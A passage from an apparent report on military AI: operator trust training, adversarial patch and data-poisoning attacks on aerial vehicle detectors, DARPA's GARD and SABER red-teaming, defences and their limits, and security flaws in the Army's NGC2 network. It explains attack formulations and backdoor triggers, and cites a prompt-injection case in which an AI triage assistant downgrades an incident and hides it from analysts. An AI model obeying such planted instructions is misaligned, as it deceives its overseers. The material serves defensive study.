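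Wood's argument is philosophical, and a handler's instinct needs checking as much as the AI's output does. Instructors could test that instinct by asking handlers to predict when the system will fail and recording how often they are right. The search-and-rescue result is a reason to do so, because participants understood their partner better but did not necessarily achieve more.

### What US forces teach

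In November 2026, the Pentagon official Mark Gorak announced that AI would become a mandatory part of training for the department's cybersecurity workforce, which has about 240,000 people in 79 kinds of job. *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) gives no course length or measure of success. Gorak described a timed practical test in which job candidates must carry out the role's tasks on a cyber range (a simulated network) and may use AI. Examiners could measure how well candidates calibrate their trust in the AI by making some of its answers wrong, though Gorak did not mention doing so.

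The Army is also training specialists. Its new robotics technicians will advise commanders on how best to deploy autonomous systems (Fletcher, 2026, *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*). Officers who move into a separate AI and machine-learning field receive graduate-level training and practise building and maintaining AI systems, then owe three years of service (Federal News Network, 2025, *Army launches AI and machine-learning career path for officers*). These specialists could do some of what Wood wants from handlers, because they will know particular systems well and can stay with them for a while. Ordinary soldiers need instruction too, and Army officials quoted in October want it to cover uncrewed systems (Stassis, 2026, *US soldiers must train on 'new basics' of unmanned systems, officials say*).

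Other courses last a few days. *AI education enhances workforce productivity* (Smith, 2026) describes a two-day class that Army War College staff taught to soldiers and civilians of the Pennsylvania National Guard in February 2026. The class covered where AI can responsibly improve planning and staff work. The Army's School of Advanced Military Studies ran a three-day practical module in July 2025, according to the U.S. Army's *Lethality, innovation, and transformation though AI education*. In spring 2026, 130 students at the Army's staff college completed an elective in which they built AI agents for their future units, according to the U.S. Army's *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters*.

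Some of this teaching covers how models work internally. Army Research Laboratory scientists have taught soldiers about convolutional layers and transformers, two building blocks of neural networks, according to the U.S. Army's *Army scientists train Soldiers on how to leverage AI technologies*. This knowledge helps an officer ask a contractor sensible questions, but a drone operator won't learn from it that a particular model confuses ambulances with supply trucks at dusk. An exercise at the staff college in November 2025 came closer to teaching calibration. The U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* shows students meeting to check an AI's predictions of how the enemy would react.

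GenAI.mil has far more users than any of these courses, with 1.3 million in May (CDO Magazine, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said 50,000 people had signed up for training by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). That is under 4 percent of users, although some of the others may have learned elsewhere. Most users presumably do office work, where a mistake is less dangerous than in targeting. But the department's staff had also created more than 100,000 agents for particular tasks, and Fortune (2026) wrote in June that it was still unclear whether the resulting work was any good.

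The stated aims of the training are a bigger concern than the sign-up figures. The Department of War designed its free GenAI.mil sessions to "build confidence in using AI". In September, *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) discussed the doctrine, training and permissions needed to make Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall wants simulations and exercises to increase operators' trust in the drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Greater trust is the right goal only for people who trust a system less than they should. If Horowitz and Kahn's curve holds for soldiers, a short course that makes novices confident could move them to the point where people defer to AI most.

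Counts of sign-ups, graduates and agents can't show whether this is happening. Instructors could find out by giving students a task with unreliable AI advice before and after the course, and comparing their results with those of students who had not yet taken it. The test need not take long, since the West Point cadets completed their survey in a median of 12 minutes.

### Time pressure and poor interfaces

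Even a well-trained operator may have too little time to think, or a screen that makes thinking difficult. Horowitz and Kahn's results partly support this objection. In the harder rounds, which combined less time with better-hidden aircraft, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often, roughly twice the effect of describing the AI as well tested. But the time limit applied to the first identification, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people have only seconds to check the advice itself.

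Operators facing a swarm of drones may have only seconds to respond. Michael Hiatt, technology chief of the counter-drone company Epirus, told an Air Force conference in September 2026 that trust in a system is crucial then. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Hiatt expects people to begin "in the loop" and eventually to start the process and then stand outside it. The problem of speed is real, though Hiatt's company has an interest in that future. When nobody can review each shot, training has to prepare operators for the decisions they still make, such as where to switch the system on, what it may engage and when to shut it down.

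A poor interface can waste the limited time an operator has. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) examines a hypothetical air traffic control system in which an AI recommends the order of landings. The recommendation might keep changing, or take the controller too long to understand. After this happens a few times, the controller may ignore the AI altogether or accept its advice without understanding it. Training can warn against both habits, but it can't fix a recommendation that takes too long to understand.

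Interface designers can stop a recommendation from flickering by changing it only when the new one is clearly better. They can also warn operators when conditions approach the edge of the operational design domain, although Larwood and colleagues note that this edge may be hard to detect. Research cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* found that the most effective designs against automation bias make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Adding explanations is less dependable, because explanations that are simplistic or demand too much thought can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

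As with Patriot's Weapon Safe control, a better design still needs trained operators. Larwood and colleagues recommend improving both training and comprehensibility, and monitoring for unusual patterns in how operators accept advice. Their example is an analysis with no human participants, so it can't show how much each remedy would help. They want developers to trace these failures during design, when engineers can still change what the operator sees.

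## Attacks on military image recognition and the defences against them

The errors in the advice were random in the aircraft identification experiments, but an enemy can choose which errors a model makes, and may not have to break into a system to cause them. Matt Turek, a deputy office director at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), has described a sticker that could stop a model from recognising an object, or make it label a tank as a school bus. He was discussing GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), a DARPA programme to build defences against such tricks, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*.

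When DARPA (2019) announced GARD, it cited a well-known case in which a vision model misclassified an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Defences at the time worked only against the specific attacks they were designed for. DARPA wanted a theory of why models can be fooled, and defences that would work against broad categories of attack.

GARD has mostly published testing tools. DARPA's *GARD* lists a virtual testbed (Armory), a software toolbox, a set of photographs of printed patches (APRICOT), and sample defences for researchers to practise on. DARPA (2021) explains that researchers can use Armory to run a defence against known attacks, change the scenario and see whether the result holds. This matters because a developer who tests a defence only against the attacks it was built for will get a misleadingly high score.

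DARPA planned to wind GARD down in fiscal 2024, and by then it had given some of the programme's tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Turek called GARD's defences state of the art, but in 2025 NIST still knew of no security proofs for widely used learning algorithms. GARD made it easier to discover that a defence fails, but it did not produce a general defence.

### How the attacks work

An object detector takes an image as a grid of numbers and returns boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1 that it contains an object. The system reports only boxes above a threshold, commonly 0.5. To hide a vehicle, an attacker only has to lower its box's confidence below the threshold.

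Engineers train the model with a loss function, which measures how wrong its output is. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the loss small. The attacker leaves the weights alone and alters the image to make the loss large. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, give the standard formulation:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to δ ∈ Δ

Here x is the image, y the correct answer, f the model, L the loss and δ the change to the image. The set Δ contains the changes the attacker can make. Without this limit the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace the whole picture with a black square.

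Early research usually let the attacker change every pixel by an amount too small to notice. A simplified model that adds up its inputs shows why this can work. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels contains about 1.2 million numbers. If the attacker changes each one just enough to move the model's score by 0.00001 in the harmful direction, the score moves by about 12 in total. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and move it by about 0.01. A model can therefore work well despite ordinary camera noise and still fail badly when an attacker calculates a change of the same size.

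A physical patch is more practical for an attacker than editing the image data directly, because an attacker can seldom tamper with the output of someone else's camera. The patch can change the image by any amount, but only within a small area, such as a vehicle's roof, and it must still work after printing and in different light.

An attacker may not need a copy of the model, because a change calculated against one model often fools another. In their 2022 RAND Corporation report, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tested this on a small classifier of everyday pictures. It classified 73 percent of unaltered images correctly. An attacker who knew everything about the classifier cut this to 8 percent, and one who had neither the model nor its training data cut it to 18 percent. Keeping both secret therefore preserved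 only ten percentage points of accuracy, although Zhang and colleagues warn that other models may give different results.

Data poisoning happens earlier, while engineers are collecting data or training the model, and can teach the model to ignore any vehicle that carries a certain mark. The poisoned model still gets a normal score on ordinary test pictures because none of them contains the mark, so a high score is not evidence that the model is free of poisoning.

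### How far detection falls

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked a detector that finds cars in aerial images. They measured the detector's performance by mean average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when it misses cars or reports ones that aren't there. When they digitally inserted an optimised roof patch into the images, the score fell from 56.2 to 6.0.

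Woo and Lee also tried a random patch with no optimised pattern, and this alone brought the score down to 20.0. So about 72 percent of the drop came from putting any patch on the roof. They attribute the damage mainly to the optimised pattern, and their other measure supports this better. The optimised patch cut the detector's confidence by 73 percent on average, and the random one cut it by 29 percent. Simulated bad weather, with no patch, lowered the score to 34.2. A fragile detector's score can fall a lot in ordinary conditions, and a tester who doesn't measure that loss separately will overestimate the effect of an attack.

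Printed patches can also work. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a detector that had never been trained on pictures from the site had an average confidence of 0.83 when detecting cars. This fell to 0.14 when they inserted a patch digitally, and to 0.01 when they fixed a printed one to a real car's roof. For a detector trained on such pictures, the printed patch lowered average confidence from 0.96 to 0.38, still below the usual threshold.

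Other results are less consistent. Woo and Lee give figures for printed patches, which their caption credits to earlier work by Du and colleagues. Patches on a car's roof left the detector with between 20 and 75 percent of its normal confidence. Strips laid on the ground around the car were the strongest attack in computer tests, where they left 14 percent, but on a real street they left 43 percent in one test and 75 percent in another. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint spoil a pattern on the ground, while a roof patch moves with the car. Ranking attacks by computer tests can therefore mislead defenders about which one to prepare for.

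These pictures all show civilian cars, and Woo and Lee's were taken from 40 to 60 metres up. A military drone may film a muddy vehicle under trees from much further away, which makes both the vehicle and any patch on it harder to pick out. Both papers also mainly test one detector, YOLOv3, and appear to build on the same earlier attack, so they confirm each other less strongly than two independent studies would.

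Practical constraints also weaken attacks. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found that the easier a camouflage is to build, the less it fools a detector, although combining a restricted pattern with changes to the vehicle's shape recovered much of the effect. Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic work implies, since an enemy needs a lot of knowledge to carry them out and often has cheaper ways to hide. Their experiment supports this only in part, because the attacker who knew nothing about the model did nearly as well as the one who knew everything. Their report also leaves out decoys, which an enemy could use to overwhelm analysts with false alarms.

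*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that an intruder who already has access to the computers will often find it more practical to attack the AI's software than to calculate an adversarial input such as a patch.

### SABER's tests of systems close to fielding

DARPA's newer programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), is meant to establish how much such attacks matter in the field. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the model. DARPA's *SABER* says that the operational risks therefore "remain largely unknown". Unlike GARD, which built defences, SABER is building a red team that will attack autonomous ground and air systems that could enter service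 within one to three years.

The red team can combine physical changes, adversarial inputs, hacking and electronic warfare, as long as the attack makes the AI fail. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages the programme, says earlier work was "overly focused on the model". He lists other weak points, including the sensors, the data pipeline and the links between components. Language models are out of scope, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), so SABER won't test the AI agents that the Pentagon is now giving to commanders.

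The slides by Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, set out two nine-month exercises. One uses a ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. The other uses a drone that has to finish its mission after jamming cuts off its operator. Each exercise has four experiments, and the red team is supposed to improve from one to the next on this measure:

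red team effectiveness = 1 ÷ (weighted average of remaining performance, time and cost)

Remaining performance is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. If an attack slows the vehicle from 20 to 10 km/h, remaining performance is 0.5. If the attack also scores 0.4 for time and 0.3 for cost, the equally weighted average is 0.4 and the effectiveness is 2.5. The goal for the fourth experiment is a 40 percent improvement, to 3.5. The team could reach it by halving the time and the cost while the vehicle still drove at 10 km/h, so commanders would need to see the three numbers separately. The slides call the inverse of the effectiveness score a proxy for security risk, but it gets smaller as attacks get more damaging, so it makes more sense as a measure of how well the system resists them.

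DARPA opened SABER to bidders in March 2025 as a 24-month programme. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, and Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The plan allows four months of preparation before the ground-vehicle exercise. If the programme began with BAE's contract, three of that exercise's four experiments would be over by early December 2026, and the drone exercise would begin in spring 2027. Kitware's later announcement suggests that the programme may be running behind those dates. The announcements cover contracts and plans but give no results, so the question DARPA posed in 2025 is still unanswered.

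### Defences in the data, the model and the sensors

Data provenance is a defence against poisoning. Engineers record where each training example came from, who labelled it and what happened to it afterwards, and they store a cryptographic fingerprint of each file so that they can detect later tampering. If they come to suspect a supplier, they can find and remove everything it provided, then retrain the model. But provenance records can't reveal that data was already poisoned when it was collected. Bastian's slides include the case of an enemy who arranges a scene so that the sensors themselves collect poisoned data, and every file from that scene would have a perfect record. Engineers still have to look for odd patterns in the data and test the finished model for hidden triggers.

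Adversarial training is aimed at altered inputs. At each step, engineers search for a change that makes the current model fail, then adjust the weights so that it gets the altered image right:

minimise over the weights: the average of [maximum over δ ∈ Δ of L(f(x + δ), y)]

The inner part is the attacker's problem and the outer part is ordinary training. The model learns to resist the changes in Δ, but an enemy who uses a different kind of change may get past it. The method can also reduce performance on unaltered images. Wang and colleagues cite falls in accuracy of up to 20 percent, and a detector that lost 36 percent of its average precision. When they tried the method with fewer than 800 training images, it was unstable and did badly in every test. Armed forces often have even fewer images of an enemy's new vehicle.

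Wang and colleagues' own method, ARMOR, avoids the search for the worst change. They black out the background in some training images, so that the model has to learn from the car, and put random patterns on the cars, so that it learns to recognise cars with patches on them. ARMOR kept a confidence of 0.92 on clean images and 0.75 against a printed patch, but the attacker had designed that patch for the undefended model. Digital patches designed against ARMOR lowered its confidence to 0.62, and the best of several variations lowered it to 0.48. That is much better than the other defences they tested, which fell to between 0.14 and 0.30, but just under the usual threshold for reporting a car. Motion blur also lowered ARMOR's confidence to 0.65 without any patch, while an ordinary detector trained on the same site stayed at 0.95.

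Adding sensors makes an attack harder because paint that confuses a camera may do nothing to radar. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining visible-light images, radar and intercepted signals. How much this helps depends on how the system combines them. Suppose a patch hides a vehicle from the camera 90 percent of the time, and radar independently misses it 20 percent of the time. If either sensor can raise an alert, the vehicle escapes 18 percent of the time (0.90 × 0.20). If both must detect the vehicle, it escapes 92 percent of the time (1 − 0.10 × 0.80), which is worse than with the camera alone. However, letting either sensor raise an alert will produce more false alarms.

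The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), a review of the field, covers research on single patches that fool visible-light and infrared detectors at the same time. If the same object on the roof can fool both cameras, they provide less protection than two cameras that fail independently, so testers have to attack the combined system as well as each part.

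Runtime monitoring checks for signs of an attack while the system is working. Woo and Lee suggest comparing consecutive video frames, since a truck that disappears from the detections for three seconds and then returns at the same spot probably never left. They also suggest looking for strange patterns on vehicle surfaces. *PAD* (2024) describes such a defence, which finds likely patches and removes them before the detector runs. It cut the attackers' success rate to 2.27 percent on GARD's APRICOT photographs.

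That figure did not hold for aerial images. Wang and colleagues found that the detector's confidence under attack was only 0.48 with PAD in place, and in one picture PAD found only one of two patches. The APRICOT patches make a detector report objects that don't exist, while the aerial ones hide a real car, so success against the APRICOT patches is not good evidence of success against the aerial ones. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences on 540 frames filmed with a phone. Those that had done well in digital tests generally did well here too, but PAD tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the image, which would give a military user a new way to miss someone.

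No monitor will catch every attack, so the speed of repair matters. Zhang and colleagues compare the problem to the contest over radar in the Second World War, when each side kept defeating the other's equipment and whichever responded faster gained an advantage. They estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and distributing new software takes hours. Noticing an attack can take any length of time, because it depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. Zhang and colleagues therefore want support teams that can detect attacks and respond quickly.

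### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Certified robustness offers a proof instead of a test score. One method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large margin, no sufficiently small change to the original image can overturn it. The size of the change it can withstand is:

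R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer is at least pA, and the probability that it gets the runner-up is at most pB. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives about 1.28 and −1.28, so

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

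The radius R measures the total change to the image, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every number in it. The guarantee covers any change below 0.64, including ones that nobody has invented yet, which testing could not achieve. Engineers can't always get a larger radius by adding more noise, because noise also reduces the classifier's confidence. If σ rises to 1 and the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3, the radius falls to about 0.52.

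A radius of 0.64 is tiny compared with the change a patch can make. In a colour image with values between 0 and 1, a 40 by 40 pixel patch that changes each of its 4,800 numbers by 0.5 moves the image a distance of 0.5 × √4,800, or about 35, which is more than 50 times the guaranteed radius. Wang and colleagues found that smoothing did badly even against a random patch, where confidence fell to 0.46. They also consider it impractical for aerial video because it needs thousands of runs per frame. At 25 frames a second, even a thousand runs per frame would mean 25,000 runs a second. Some certified defences are designed for patches, but Wang and colleagues report that one of them, ObjectSeeker, breaks down when the patches are large or numerous.

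The guarantee also covers only whether the answer stays the same, not whether it is correct. If a model trained on poisoned data labels a marked tank as a truck, smoothing can certify "truck". The guarantee doesn't cover a new viewing angle or a vehicle under a net, since these change far more of the image than the radius allows. It also doesn't cover an intruder who edits the label after the classifier has finished. In an assurance case, the certificate can support a narrow claim about small changes to particular images, but the claim that a drone will find tanks in a war needs other evidence.

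### Human oversight as a security control

No complete technical defence is available, so armed forces rely instead on a person to check the output. In *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), written for the UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), Stuart Nelson of the innovation company Plexal examines whether human review counts as a security control. A security control is a safeguard that makes an attack less likely to succeed or limits the harm.

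Nelson accepts that human oversight is necessary, at least for now, and that it works well for slow, low-risk tasks. He says its main purpose is to ensure that somebody answers for a system's wrong decisions. But accountability does not help anyone stop an attack. Nelson argues that people may be too slow to oversee systems that act on their own, and that they "can't catch what [they] can't see". The explanation on the screen may also come from an AI and hide the fault. Nelson gives no data, but the way armed forces would use image recognition gives his argument a good deal of support.

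In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, AI searches more imagery than people could look at, and analysts review only its positive detections. They can catch a decoy this way but not a vehicle hidden from the model, because they never see images in which the model detects nothing. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf, 2026) describes the same problem in an office where an AI assistant sorts security alerts. An attacker plants instructions in a document that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant then downgrades a serious incident and never passes it to a human analyst. The attack involves no stolen password, no server break-in and no mistake by the analyst.

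The reply to Nelson is that people can be an effective control if they have evidence the attacker hasn't corrupted. Patches, for example, exploit a difference between how models and people process a picture, so a person who looks at the original frame will usually see a car with an odd poster on its roof. The review process only has to show a person some of those frames.

Suppose analysts check a random 1 percent of the frames in which the model found nothing, and a car hidden from the model stays in view for 200 frames, or eight seconds of video. The chance that they see at least one frame containing the car is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, about 87 percent. One video feed would produce a frame to check every four seconds, which a person could manage for a while. A thousand feeds would produce 250 frames a second. Analysts would then have to check a much smaller share of the frames, and their checks would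 be better at revealing that an enemy has found a weakness than at catching each vehicle.

Training has to prepare analysts for this job. Nelson wants users to learn to question AI-generated explanations, but they also need to know which other sensor or report they can check and whom to tell when the model misses something obvious. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado lacked both the codes and the wider air picture, which scepticism could not have supplied. An analyst with a second source can start the repair that Zhang and colleagues describe, even if the first attack succeeds.

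Wan, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, tested a related idea in a simulated surveillance mission. Ground robots photograph possible targets, an AI agent classifies them, and a human analyst helps when the classification is uncertain. An attacker can take over a robot, plant a hidden function in the AI or manipulate the analyst. To detect this, the command centre mixes in bait tasks with known answers. It plants objects for the robots to find, gives the AI validation questions and shows the analyst known images. The centre lowers its trust in any robot, AI agent or analyst that does badly. If trust falls below a certain level, it reinstalls the robot's software, retrains the AI or replaces the analyst.

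Under heavy attack, the team with these checks completed about 80 percent of its missions, eight times as many as the baseline team, according to the paper's abstract. The introduction gives a completion rate of 60 percent under frequent attacks. Both figures depend on how Wan and colleagues modelled the attacker, and a simulation can't show how a tired soldier would react to learning that a robot teammate had been giving false information. An enemy who learned to recognise the bait tasks could also behave well on them and cheat on the rest.

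The AI brings in the analyst only when its own uncertainty passes a threshold, and that uncertainty also determines how much weight the analyst's estimate gets. If the uncertainty is 0.3, the analyst's estimate counts for 30 percent of the total. A tampered model that produces wrong answers with low uncertainty would therefore never bring in the analyst. The bait tasks are necessary because they let the command centre detect such a model without relying on the model's own measure of uncertainty.

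Wan and colleagues also consider that an enemy could deceive or bribe the analyst whose approval is supposed to make the system safe, a risk that discussions of human oversight often leave out. Their simulation assumes that the attacker can't alter the command centre's critical software, which runs in protected hardware. An intruder who could change the bait results at the command centre could make a compromised robot look reliable and have an honest analyst replaced.

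## Security flaws in a US Army command network and the US rules for securing AI

Wan and colleagues simulated attacks on a surveillance team, assuming that no intruder could alter the command centre's critical software. In September 2025, a US Army official warned that an enemy might get into the prototype of the Army's new command network and stay there undetected.

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) network combines data from radios, sensors, vehicles and planning tools so that commanders can decide faster. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, describes four layers, from top to bottom: the applications soldiers use, the shared data store and AI services those applications draw on, the servers and cloud computing, and the radios and satellite links. In July 2025, the Army gave Anduril, which makes drones and battlefield software, a $100 million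 contract to build a prototype for a division. Inside Defense's *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype* lists six partners, including Microsoft and the data-analysis company Palantir. Lockheed Martin is building a second prototype for another division.

### The memo of 5 September 2025

Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed the memo. He was also the prototype's authorising official, the person who decides whether the Army can accept a system's security risk. The trade publication Breaking Defense revealed the memo in early October. Reuters, which had also seen it, gave the details in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025).

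Chiulli found that any authorised user could open every application and all the data on the platform, whatever their security clearance or duties. The platform kept no log of what users did, so neither a soldier who misused classified files nor an intruder with that soldier's password would leave a record. It also hosted applications from outside suppliers that the Army had never assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Three more were still under review, each with over 200 vulnerabilities to assess. The higher counts don't necessarily mean greater danger, because code scanners flag many weaknesses that an attacker can't reach, and the Army had not yet separated the dangerous findings from the harmless ones.

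He concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because an enemy was likely to gain lasting access unnoticed. In *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau quotes him complaining about a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight.

These flaws are lapses in ordinary cybersecurity and none involves machine learning, but they can invalidate the assurance of any AI on the network. If an intruder used a stolen password to change a friendly unit's recorded position, every application using the shared data would show the wrong position, and so would an AI model that had passed all its tests. Without logs, investigators could not tell who had changed the record or which decisions had relied on it.

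Performance trials would not have exposed the problem. Later that month, soldiers fired 26 live howitzer missions at Fort Carson, Colorado, and Anduril reported that crews using its software fired in seconds while crews on the older system struggled with delays. GAO reported that the Army also rated the prototype as having low technical risk. That rating concerns whether a company can build what it has promised, so a system with low technical risk can still have very high security risk.

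### How the companies and the Army replied

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and told Reuters that it had already dealt with the concerns during normal development. Palantir said that no vulnerabilities had been found in its own platform. Palantir's statement may be true without contradicting Chiulli, since the flaws he counted were in third-party applications and the open access was a property of the whole prototype.

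Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) reports a more specific explanation from Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey. He said that the company's software, Lattice, already had the missing security features, but that the first prototype had not included them and Anduril had since switched them on. This plausibly explains how the company could fix access and logging quickly, but not what happened to the vulnerabilities in other companies' code, which their developers had to repair.

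Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the process had helped the Army find the vulnerabilities and put mitigations in place (quoted in Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). On 3 October, four weeks after the memo, he told Reuters that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. If so, the memo did what a security assessment should do, although the assurances about the repairs came from the network's builder and the Army, its buyer.

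Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, said "Writing a memo is not how we're going to do business" and wanted officials to raise such concerns in conversation. A conversation is faster and harder to leak, but a later assessor can't check it to see which flaws Chiulli found or whether anyone fixed them. Chiulli's job was to accept or refuse a risk on the Army's behalf, and an assurance case needs evidence that remains available after staff leave. Garciga was due to leave his own post the following June.

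### What had changed by late 2026

By August 2026, the network had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Army officials told reporters at an exercise in the Mojave Desert that every application now went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it could run, and that security teams kept scanning it afterwards. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), the Army had also excluded vendors that could not meet its security requirements. These steps address the unvetted applications in Chiulli's memo.

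There was also some evidence of better monitoring. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it. Detecting such behavior is hard without records of what software is doing. But the tools can make mistakes, and a unit in combat could lose a working application because of a false alarm.

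An early version of the login made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles. Commanders pushed the vendors to let soldiers log in once, with further security checks in the background. This is easier to use, but if an enemy captures a tablet while its owner is still logged in, the background checks have to protect it. Some soldiers were still learning to use the tablets and kept whiteboard maps as a backup, which they could also compare with the screen.

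It is less clear how well the whole network would resist a capable attacker. Army Cyber Command had carried out cyber defence assessments alongside the tests for a year. But according to GAO, an Army evaluation of a test in January and February 2026 deferred to future events the review of system vulnerabilities and an assessment of how the network would survive emerging threats. In December 2025, The Washington Times (2025) reported that the defence bill then before Congress would withhold half of NGC2's development money until the Army secretary sent lawmakers a report on the programme.

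The Army began fielding parts of NGC2 beyond the test divisions in September 2026. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that the corps was receiving only the servers and communications equipment, so it did not yet have the data and application layers, where Chiulli had found the flaws. Another corps, based in Washington state, was due to start receiving software for the full system in October. That month, the Army also awarded nine companies $93.6 million to build more applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

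The Army has some good reasons to move quickly. An official in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* argues that the bigger danger to national security is "not moving fast enough". NGC2 replaces equipment that the Army started fielding in 2004, and in Ukraine a unit's radio signals can bring a drone attack within minutes. While a unit waits for perfectly secure software, it may be using a network that exposes it to other dangers.

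### How a system gets authority to operate

The standard procedure for granting an authority to operate is the Risk Management Framework, which the Pentagon's AI office lists in ai.mil's *Pathway to AI Readiness* among the rules that developers need to know. The framework has seven steps:

1. The programme office defines where the system begins and ends, and names the people responsible for its security.
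2. It rates how much harm would follow if an enemy read, altered or blocked the system's data.
3. It uses that rating to select security controls from a government catalogue. These include giving users only the access they need and logging what they do.
4. Developers build the controls and document how each one works.
5. An assessor tests the controls and lists the weaknesses, and the programme office plans how to fix them.
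6. The authorising official weighs the remaining risk against the need for the system. The official can approve it, typically for up to three years, approve it with conditions, allow only testing, or refuse.
7. The programme office monitors the system for new flaws and significant changes, which may require a new assessment.

Access limits and activity logs are among the most basic controls in step three, so Chiulli's findings were serious even for an early prototype. The procedure gives one identifiable person the power to stop a system and requires engineers to write down why they believe the system is secure.

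The approval process is also slow. Garciga said that the authorisers would put together an 80-page document for each system, and that the Army had reduced the number of officials who approve work at network level to about seven. Some Army organisations wouldn't talk to a vendor that lacked an authority to operate, according to DefenseScoop's *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (2026). This could leave a new company unable to find the customer it needed to get through the approval process.

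### Why one approval fits badly with constant updates

Anduril planned to develop NGC2 for three weeks at a time, trying the result in the field after each round. An approval lasting three years would cover about 52 versions at that pace. If each of 40 applications changed every three weeks, the network would have almost 700 changes a year, and an 80-page document for each change would come to about 55,000 pages.

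Authorising officials avoid this by allowing minor changes without a new approval. That keeps the workload manageable, but many minor changes can add up to a system very different from the one they approved. Learned models make it harder to decide what counts as minor. An engineer can replace a model's weights without changing the surrounding code, so a code scanner finds nothing new even though the model now makes different mistakes.

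The department's answer is a continuous authority to operate, in which the official approves the process that produces the software, including its automated tests and monitoring. Developers can then release new versions without seeking approval each time. In April 2026, the Army had four platforms with this status and was waiting for the department's approval to extend the policy to the whole service, according to Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026). Garciga said one platform had cut delivery time from 30–45 days to about a week and had gone from two simultaneous development projects to 23. Another delivered new cyber defence code every day with little human review.

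These figures measure speed. To know whether the releases are also secure, the Army would need to count the flaws that reach soldiers and measure how long each one remains. A continuous approval is only as reliable as the tests in the pipeline. If those tests cover only known flaws in code, a poisoned image classifier will pass as easily as a sound one.

Approval of a platform doesn't show that everything running on it is secure either. In October 2025, Garciga expected the Palantir cloud service that NGC2 relies on to receive continuous approval within about a week. Intelligence Community News' *Palantir earns DISA authorization for PFCS Forward* reports a different step in February 2026, when a defence agency extended the service's existing authorisation to equipment on customers' premises and in the field. This kind of authorisation covers the hosting, but the flaws Chiulli counted were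 in the applications.

In October 2026, Chiulli, by then the Army's acting chief information officer, announced Project Gatekeeper to deal with those applications. Even before they have a contract, companies can submit code to an isolated environment, where an AI scans it. Chiulli wants a company to get a "green check mark" within minutes. He argued that unless the Army gave vendors a route it could monitor, it would not know how their code arrived. Officials said they would not lower the security requirements.

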